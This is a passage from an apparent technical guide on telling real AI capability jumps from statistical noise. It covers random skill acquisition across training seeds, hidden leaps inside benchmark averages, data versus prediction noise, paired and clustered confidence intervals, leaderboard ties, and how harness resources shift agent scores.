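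In their third experiment, which is closer to a test of understanding, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that is barking has eaten", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Has the dog that is barking eaten?" A simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Is the dog that barking has eaten?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the wrong one and scored 0%. All these models would have scored nearly the same on an ordinary test made of sentences like those in training.

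### How a smooth probability produces a leap

These results suggest a way to reconcile the smooth curves with the sudden ones. The probability that a training run acquires a skill may rise smoothly with model size, even though each model either has the skill or lacks it.

Suppose a run scores 85% if it acquires the skill and 5% if it does not. If 20% of runs acquire the skill at the smallest model size, the mean score is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 5 = 21%. The table extends the calculation to three larger sizes. The last column applies if the developer trains one model of each size and the runs are independent.

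| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score of all runs | Chance of an 80-point leap from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 21% | – |
| Second | 40% | 37% | 32% |
| Third | 60% | 53% | 36% |
| Largest | 80% | 69% | 32% |

The mean rises by a steady 16 points per step, although no model scores 37% or 53%. A developer with one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 85% somewhere in the series, and a 39% chance of seeing at least one model score 80 points lower than the next smaller one.

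A lucky training run differs from a lucky test result because a model that gains a skill through its training seed really has the skill. People who face the risk need to know about it just as much as if the developer had planned it. This can be a capability jump, but it isn't evidence that progress in general has accelerated.

The expected gain is also harder to state here. If the second model failed, the best forecast for the third is a 60% chance of gaining 80 points and a 40% chance of gaining nothing. The average is 48 points, but no model can gain that amount, so a forecaster should give the two outcomes and their probabilities instead.

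The example also shows that one failed test can't establish what other models of the same size can do. When the second model scores 5%, its developer may wrongly report that models of this size lack the skill, even though 40% of training runs at that size would have produced it. A competitor who trains a similar model could easily get a different result.

Sometimes the probability of success falls as models grow. In a counting task that Zhao and colleagues studied, the mean score dropped over a range of widths and then recovered, while the average score of the successful runs kept improving. The mean dropped because fewer of the wider models had learned to count. Reporting only the mean would have hidden this and made wider models look worse at counting.

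Berti and colleagues also summarise work by Sun and Wang, who examined benchmark results for 1,186 models in one collection and 4,569 in another and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This looks like evidence against sudden jumps, but a curve through thousands of different models could be smooth for the same reason as the mean in the table. Such a curve shows how the population of models changes, but is little help in predicting whether one developer's next model will jump.

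### What changes inside a model

If a skill really arrives suddenly, something inside the model should change at the same time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints. They studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

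One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training, and larger models did so earlier on average. The probability of the right token, which is a continuous metric, stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps.

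The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. The relevant heads had spread their attention almost evenly, but after the rise they concentrated on the few tokens that mattered, such as the one to copy. To test whether this change was responsible, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the rise into the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement.

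In further experiments on artificial tasks, longer inputs turned gradual learning into a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss. With the longest inputs, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered attention towards the right tokens, the models learned almost at once.

The insertion test makes this stronger evidence of a sudden internal change than a score curve alone. But the Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks are elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated skills. At the two largest sizes, the models learned the number task with every seed, so a frontier model would presumably learn it in any run. If luck matters for frontier models, it probably affects skills they are only just able to learn.

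Other work on small models suggests that some skills arrive suddenly and others don't. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that small networks went through the same sequence of sharp drops in loss with every seed as they learned to copy facts, but that some later abilities appeared together without a sharp transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden shift from fragments to real words in a model trained on Shakespeare, visible in vocabulary statistics but not in the loss. This result supports using specific metrics, but it comes from a single model with 3.6 million parameters, so it provides almost no evidence about frontier systems.

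General language prediction varies far less between runs. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from models of up to 12 billion parameters. Models with different designs and seeds passed through very similar phases, and three simple properties of words and their contexts explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models assigned. Particular skills could still arrive at random, since a skill that affects few words hardly changes how well a model predicts ordinary text overall.

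### Sudden gains during post-training

Developers also improve a finished base model through post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a skill it completely lacked. They used a family of programming puzzles in an invented language and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that had failed every puzzle in 128 attempts.

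Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing, because there were no successes to reward. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped at first, but this score levelled off after about 100 steps while complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. The team then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch, then improved abruptly to nearly 100%.

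An evaluator who extrapolated from the partial-credit score would have expected very little improvement. The p^L calculation would not have helped either, because it needs a continuous score that keeps improving. The result matters for frontier models because a company can release several versions of one base model with different post-training, so a leap like this could occur between two versions of the same size. The main experiment used a small model and one narrow family of puzzles, although Sun and colleagues report the same pattern with other models and problem types.

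*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for such plateaus. When the training problems include short and long tasks, the model solves the short ones first. If the next longer tasks are much harder, nearly all the rewards it gets on them come from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Once it can produce some fully correct solutions, the rewards become informative and performance rises quickly. A flat score may therefore rise later if there is a large gap in difficulty between training problems.

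### How averages over tasks and questions hide a leap

Suppose a benchmark averages 20 tasks and a new model gains 80 points on one of them while the others stay the same. The average rises by only 80/20 = 4 points. If the expected gain was 4 points, the model appears exactly on trend, even if that task is writing malware. Combined capability indices can dilute a jump in the same way.

An average can rise smoothly even when every task improves in a single jump. If each of the 20 tasks jumps by 80 points, one task per checkpoint, the average rises by 4 points at every checkpoint and forms a straight line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar explanation for smooth loss curves, the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues. In this model, a network learns many separate units of skill, each possibly all at once. Some units are useful much more often than others in the training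 text, so the network learns them at different times and the total loss falls steadily.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover such leaps from a smooth curve without deciding in advance which skills to look for. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each of 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. They then grouped tokens whose losses had changed in similar ways. The groups matched digit positions, such as hundreds or thousands, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry.

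The researchers found the carrying skill by also separating the change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved. One token can depend on several skills, and this step helps separate their effects. The purest resulting group was 97% carries. The method also found groups that corresponded to grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It requires very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so it is not yet a practical check for a frontier model. Grouping the loss or score of individual questions takes much less computation, and in the arithmetic experiment even that revealed more than the average did.

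Averages also hide differences between training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Pythia seeds, compared 50 training runs. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds except for two outliers, both of which had sudden spikes in loss during training. Yet seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models each spread their answers evenly across four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same option on about 63% of questions.

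Narrower tests can also vary more than broad ones, so a stable average doesn't guarantee that the score for a particular skill is stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a standard model's average score varied by 0.5 points over three seeds, while its score on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points. The measured effect of a new training method on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either that the method hurt grammar or that it helped.

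### How to look for a hidden jump

Before averaging results, evaluators should plot every run at each model size as its own point and give each task its own curve. The share of successful runs and the average score of those runs are more informative than the overall mean, which may not match any actual model's score. When a task stands out, evaluators should compare its gain with the gain expected for that task rather than for the whole benchmark.

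Testing intermediate checkpoints can show when a skill appeared and whether it arrived at once or gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a separate metric for each capability at every checkpoint, and warns that a total loss curve without a bump is no evidence that nothing changed. When tests are expensive, the evaluator can use binary search, testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. A Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, so this takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search works only if the model keeps the skill once it has acquired it, which Baherwani and colleagues checked for their tasks.

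Plotting scores against loss can help explain a jump that appears in a plot of scores against training computation. If the new model lies on the same score-loss curve as its predecessors, it probably gained the skill by reaching a lower loss, perhaps past a threshold. If it scores much better than its loss predicts, likely explanations include different training data, post-training or leaked test answers. The comparison requires measuring every model's loss on the same held-out text and correcting for how each model splits text into tokens. Outside evaluators will usually need the developer's help, because companies that sell access to a model don't have to publish its loss.

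When there are enough runs, the evaluator should test whether their scores form two clusters, using a continuous metric as well as accuracy. The dip test for this needs many runs, and an evaluator can learn very little from the usual two or three. If 20% of runs acquire a skill, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that three runs will all fail to acquire it. The evaluator needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

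For dangerous skills, developers should keep the result of every question, along with a label for the skill it tests. In a 500-question test of hacking knowledge, 25 questions might concern one way of breaking into industrial equipment. A rise from 0% to 80% on those questions adds only 4 percentage points to the total score, and developers who kept only the totals could not look for it later. Baherwani and colleagues found that even the questions within one task may change at different times, so a task average can hide a series of sudden gains.

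### When there is only one training run

Frontier developers generally train their largest models only once because of the cost. One run is enough to find out whether that model has a skill, since evaluators can test the model directly. Extra runs matter for forecasting the next model, judging what a competitor might obtain with similar resources, and explaining why the new model is better.

Repeating only the end of training takes less compute than repeating full runs and can partly substitute for it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) restarted a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the point where 90% of training was complete and finished it on three separate sets of data. The average score over ten tasks hardly changed (55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%), but the score on one test of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three versions share the first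 90% of their training, so a skill gained or missed by chance in that part will look stable. The method therefore gives a minimum for the variation between full runs.

Post-training is usually much cheaper to repeat than the initial training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that scores varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error implied by a 1,000-question benchmark. A frontier developer could repeat post-training a few times from the same base model and test each version for dangerous skills. If only some versions have a skill, a later version may well acquire it, even if the released one lacks it.

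Developers can also train many small models to estimate how the probability of success changes with size. In the Pythia experiments, larger models acquired skills more reliably, so a skill that appears in a few small runs deserves close attention in the next large one. The drop in Zhao and colleagues' counting task shows that this extrapolation can fail. Extrapolation also cannot cover skills that no small model acquires.

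If none of this is possible, the evaluator can still check the single run's checkpoints and question-level results for a recent leap, or for a skill that appears in some questions but not yet in others. If the model fails a test, the evaluator should then report only on that model, for example "this model did not complete the attack", and not claim that models of its size cannot.

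## Measuring chance variation in benchmark scores

If the scoring rule does not explain a rise in scores, the next explanation to check is chance. Evaluators need to know where the chance error in a score comes from, because the source determines whether they should add questions or repeat the test. The standard error does not show the source.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Chance enters a score in two ways. The test contains one set of questions when it could equally well have contained another, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise. By the law of total variance, the two add up:

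total variance = data variance + prediction variance

If pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, the data variance is the variance of pᵢ across questions, and the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For right-or-wrong questions, the two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. Dividing this sum by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the usual standard error.

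Suppose two models both average 50% on tests of 100 questions. The first always gets the same half of the questions right, so it scores 50 every time it retakes a test, but it might score 45 or 55 on 100 new questions. The second has a 50% chance of getting each question right, so its score varies by about 5 points when it retakes the same test. Both models have a standard error of 5 points, but it is all data noise for the first and all prediction noise for the second.

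Real models lie in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two harnesses. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next token. Wang's theoretical model of the noise predicts a similar figure. It assumes that success rates across questions follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which the model answers many questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Half the total variance is then prediction noise, so at a 50% pass rate on 500 questions its standard deviation is √(0.125/500), or 1.6 points.

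Repeating a test on the same questions measures only prediction noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for this reason. Suppose an agent tries each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks five times and passes half of its attempts, with data and prediction variance equal. The variation between runs gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the average, but including data noise raises it to 4.1 points.

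Run-to-run variation can also be larger than either formula allows. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If tasks within a run were independent, Wang's model would predict a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and the theoretical maximum would be 4.7. Something probably shifted the results of many tasks in a run in the same direction. This may be partly because another AI model did the grading and wrote new marking criteria each time.

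Neither kind of noise includes the variation between training runs. Both describe the uncertainty about one finished model.

### Paired comparison

If two models A and B take different tests, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of their variances:

unpaired variance = (Var[A] + Var[B])/n

where Var[A] is the variance of model A's marks across questions and n is the number of questions in each test. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one mark from the other on each question and calculate the variance of those differences:

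paired variance = (Var[A] + Var[B] − 2Cov[A, B])/n

The covariance, Cov[A, B], is positive when the two models tend to find the same questions hard. Question difficulty then affects both scores and partly cancels out in the difference between them. Calculating the covariance requires the old model's result on every question, which is one more reason to save those results.

Wang measured the paired variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found a useful regularity. For models of similar accuracy, it is about the same as the variance of a single score:

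Var[A − B] ≈ E[A](1 − E[A])

where E[A] is model A's pass rate. The Beta model explains why. Suppose both models have the same chance of success on each question. The data noise then cancels completely, and the prediction noise of the two models adds up to 2 × p(1 − p)/2 = p(1 − p). An unpaired comparison has twice that variance.

The table shows how large the difference between two models' scores must be to reach the 5% significance level when both models score about 50% and answer each question once.

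| Number of questions | Standard error of one score | Difference needed, unpaired | Difference needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 89 | 5.3 points | 15 points | 10 points |

For right-or-wrong questions, the paired test only needs two counts. If the new model wins W questions that the old one fails, and loses L questions that the old one passes, the test statistic is

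z = (W − L)/√(W + L)

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Under Wang's rule, two models near 50% disagree on about a quarter of the questions, or 125 out of 500. A split of 73 to 51 gives z = 1.98 and a gain of 4.4 points. The exact version of this test, which does not rely on the normal distribution, is slightly stricter and would require about 74 to 50.

The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guess, their errors are nearly independent, so pairing helps much less. The rule also assumes one answer per question. Averaging several answers can reduce the noise further, as Wang shows for the 164 problems of HumanEval:

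| Type of comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work best together, because pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise.

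### When repeated runs help

Other results seem to contradict this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. They calculated that even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model.

These percentages apply to a single model's score, whereas Wang's largest gains are for paired differences. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about three quarters of a single run's variance was data noise, because models passed all five attempts or failed all five on roughly 80% of the problems. Repeats reduce only the prediction noise, so they help more with paired differences, where much of the data noise cancels out.

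The next table shows this for two models, each with a variance of 100 units, 75 from data noise and 25 from prediction noise. The correlation measures how closely the models' success rates on individual questions move together.

| Quantity | Data variance | Prediction variance | Most that repeats can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 75 | 25 | 13% |
| Paired difference, correlation 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 23% |
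| Paired difference, correlation 0.7 | 45 | 50 | 31% |
| Paired difference, correlation 0.9 | 15 | 50 | 52% |

Repeats are therefore most valuable for comparing closely related models, such as two versions of one base model. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

The test settings also contribute to the contrast. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. Wang found that prediction noise usually dominates at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, where answers vary more. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found mostly prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2. The total noise was nearly the same at both, so lowering the temperature is a poor way to get a more precise score. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a model's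 chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes 0 or 1. The total variance stays at 1/4, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so repeating the questions can no longer reduce the error.

Using both pairing and repeated runs doesn't guarantee a clear result. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and compared each adjacent pair on the same problems, using all five runs, but still could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs. Averaging over runs cannot make up for having only 99 problems when the models are nearly equal.

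Evaluators can also misuse repeats by counting every attempt as a new question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains the error with a model that gives the same answers each time. Suppose it beats its predecessor on six questions and loses on three. Then z is 1.0, which is no evidence of a difference. Counting ten identical runs as separate questions would turn the counts into 60 and 30 and raise z to 3.2, although the reruns add no information. Evaluators can avoid this by averaging the attempts on each question before calculating the standard error across questions.

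Averaging over many repeats also makes very small differences statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and model B has 61%. Enough repeats will establish that difference, yet both models would score 100% if they answered each question many times and took the majority answer. An average can also rank the wrong model higher when users can check answers. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a higher average than one with a 10% chance on every problem. But someone who can try many times and recognise a correct solution will eventually solve every problem with the second model. Evaluators of hacking skills should therefore report success over many attempts as well as the average.

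### The test itself or questions like it

The right interval depends on what the evaluator wants to infer. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) recommends stating whether a result refers to benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the test's own questions, so its interval should include only prediction noise, while an interval for generalized accuracy should also include data noise. The usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

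When Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs of the same 99 problems as if they were 495 separate problems, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves.

The distinction also affects how many repeats are enough. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, which estimates that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points is enough to produce almost exactly these numbers, so they appear to leave out data noise. If so, 36 runs would show that a model had improved by a point on those 500 tasks, but not that it had improved at repairing software in general.

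NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 frontier models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how ability and difficulty are distributed, although the method provides some ways to check them.

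### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

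Miller brought clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to language model tests. The method adds the covariances between questions in the same group to the variance. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school exams, it was only about 10% larger.

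For groups of equal size, there is a simple approximation:

ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error = √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the approximation on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each mathematics problem by changing names and numbers. Here ρ was about 0.74. For 100 problems made from 10 templates, the formula gives √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8, which means they carry about as much information as 13 independent problems.

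Scores on repeated draws of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates, compared with 2.7 points when they came from 100. The second figure slightly understates the variation because those draws used a large share of the available templates. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true score in only 51% of the draws from 10 templates.

Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. Qiu's intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. On tests of 40 software tasks, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one, since a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Estimating ρ from other data and using it to widen the intervals solved most of this problem.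 The widened intervals contained the true score 93 to 98% of the time, as long as each problem's score was the plain average of its attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new evaluation. Repositories, with a ρ of about 0.04, mattered much less there than templates did in GSM-Symbolic.

To compare two models, the evaluator should apply the clustered formula to the question-by-question differences in their scores. If both models score poorly on the same passages, taking differences also cancels out part of the clustering.

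### Small tests and extreme scores

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller recommends such intervals for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the intervals are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, these 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also failed on small tests.

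The worst errors occur near 0 and 100%. A model that fails all 20 questions has an estimated standard error of √(0 × 1/20) = 0, so the interval shrinks to a point and suggests certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The extra terms keep the interval between 0 and 100% and give it a positive width at both ends.

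| Correct answers out of 20 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

A Bayesian interval that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely gives nearly the same results. After S successes in n questions, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for harder cases because these methods extend to paired comparisons and clustered questions. In their small-sample simulations of these two cases, the standard alternatives produced intervals that were too narrow.

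The same formulas apply to repeated attempts at one task. For Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. This interval covers prediction noise on that one simulation. It doesn't measure how the model would do against other networks, however many attempts AISI makes.

A few very hard tasks can still be strong evidence. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the model could not have guessed the solution. If an old model fails a task ten times out of ten and its successor succeeds ten times out of ten, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The evaluator can conclude that ability on this task has changed, but needs to test more tasks to find out how far the change extends.

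### Statistical ties on leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models by score, often to a tenth of a point. Near the top, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified and the ten best on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs on either benchmark. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 3.6 points. By Wang's rule, at a pass rate of about 78%, even a single comparison needs a gap of roughly that size to be significant.

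Two other analyses of SWE-bench Verified mostly agree:

- Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that 39 of the 45 top-ten pairs either had an interval that included zero or differed by less than 2 points. Five pairs had a clear winner, but none did once Huang used intervals that allow for all 45 comparisons.
- *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied the exact paired test to neighbours in the top thirty and separated none of the 29 pairs. On a larger version of the benchmark with 2,294 tasks, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Those systems also varied far more in ability, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, so the larger number of tasks is only part of the explanation.

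Such ties can easily hide real differences. Dong and colleagues calculate that their test has 80% power only for differences of about 6.3 points, so it would usually miss a real gain of 3 points. They recommend grouping models into tiers that the data can distinguish instead of ranking them individually.

Tests that record more than a pass or a fail can separate models with fewer tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compared current models on 100 software tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with a paired 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.7, so the two are tied. The interval's half-width is about 5.5 points, whereas Wang's rule would give almost 10 for 100 right-or-wrong tasks at a 50% pass rate. The two models had equal scores on only six tasks, so the scoring must record more than success or failure. The same test easily separated Opus 5.5 from Claude Fable 5.1, which scored lower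 on 82 of the 100 tasks.

A significant lead can still depend on a few tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined the leading models on ten leaderboards from several areas of AI. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the higher average failed at least one of three checks: its lead was very small relative to the variation between tasks, it won on no more than 60% of tasks, or removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer reversed the order. Counting wins and losses by task takes almost no extra work and shows whether a rise is broad or comes from one skill.

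### Choosing the questions, repeats and interval

An evaluator who wants to know whether chance explains a rise can proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the target.** Decide whether the claim concerns these questions or the ability they sample. For a capability jump it is usually the ability, so the interval must include data noise.

2. **Estimate the number of questions.** With one answer per question, both models near 50% and 80% power, Wang's rule implies about 780 independent questions to detect a difference of 5 points and about 2,200 to detect 3 points. If the questions come in groups, multiply these numbers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, or better, add new groups.

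3. **Run a small pilot.** Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs, which are enough to estimate both kinds of noise. For each model, calculate the variance of its answers within each question and average it over the questions to get the prediction variance. To get the data variance of the difference, take the variance of the question-by-question differences between the averaged scores, then subtract the two models' prediction variances divided by the number of runs. Without this subtraction, Wang's estimate of the paired data noise was off by about 70% with five answers per question.

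4. **Choose the number of repeats.** With K answers per question from each model, Miller's formula for the variance of a paired difference is

   (data variance of the difference + prediction variance of A/K + prediction variance of B/K)/n

   In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from 1 to 10 answers reduces the difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6. In general, once K is four times the ratio of prediction variance to data variance, the standard error is within 12% of its minimum. When the evaluator can also buy new questions, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of repeats is

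   K = √(prediction variance/data variance × cost of a question/cost of a run)

They derived it for single scores, but it also holds for a paired difference if the evaluator uses the paired variances and counts one run of both models as a single run. If a new task costs 100 times as much as a run, the best K with the variances in the table of repeats is about 6 for a single score and about 18 for a paired difference with a correlation of 0.9.

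5. **Choose the interval** according to the data:

| Data | Interval to report |
|---|---|
| One model, one right-or-wrong answer per question | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
| One model, several answers per question | Interval from the question averages, never from pooled answers |
| Two models, several hundred or more shared questions | Paired normal interval |
| Two models, a small shared test | Paired Bayesian interval, with the counts of wins and losses |
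| Questions in many groups | Clustered interval |
| Questions in a few groups | Ordinary interval widened with a ρ estimated from other data |

6. **Compare the interval with the expected gain.** In the earlier example of a 400-question test with an old pass rate of 50% and an expected gain of 10 points, an unpaired comparison required an observed rise of about 17 points. Pairing lowers the standard error from 3.5 to about 2.5 points, so a rise of about 15 points is enough. To detect a jump four times out of five, the true rise has to be about 17 points instead of nearly 20. Averaging repeated answers would lower both numbers further, provided that the old and new models took the test under the same conditions.

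## Checking whether the test conditions changed

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness. The model chooses each action, but the harness determines which earlier steps the model can still see, which tools it can use, what happens after an error and when the attempt ends. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by combination of model and harness. If a new model is tested with a better harness or looser limits than its predecessor, the rise in the score includes the effect of those changes.

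A confidence interval does not account for a change in test conditions, because it assumes that the conditions stay the same. If a longer time limit adds 3 points to the new model's score, the estimated rise is 3 points too high however many questions the test has. Adding questions makes the error more convincing, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. By Wang's rule for paired comparisons, 3 points is 1.3 standard errors on a test with 500 questions but 6 standard errors on a test with 10,000.

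### Memory and processing power

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, posted in February 2026, reports that a Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no resource cap than with the strictest one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. They ran the benchmark with six resource settings and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The strictest setting held every task to its recommended memory and processing power.

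Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. The software that manages containers reserves memory for each one and shuts it down if its memory use reaches a limit. In the strict setting, the limit equaled the reserved amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% in the strict setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a cap.

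Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, the score rose by about 2 points, which was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra resources made other solutions workable. In one task, the agent must fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing standard data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A new model could therefore gain or lose points just because it uses tools that need more memory.

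The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting the shutdown limit above the reserved amount, but not so high that scores start to rise. It also advises treating leaderboard gaps under 3 points sceptically until the setups match.

### Time and token budgets

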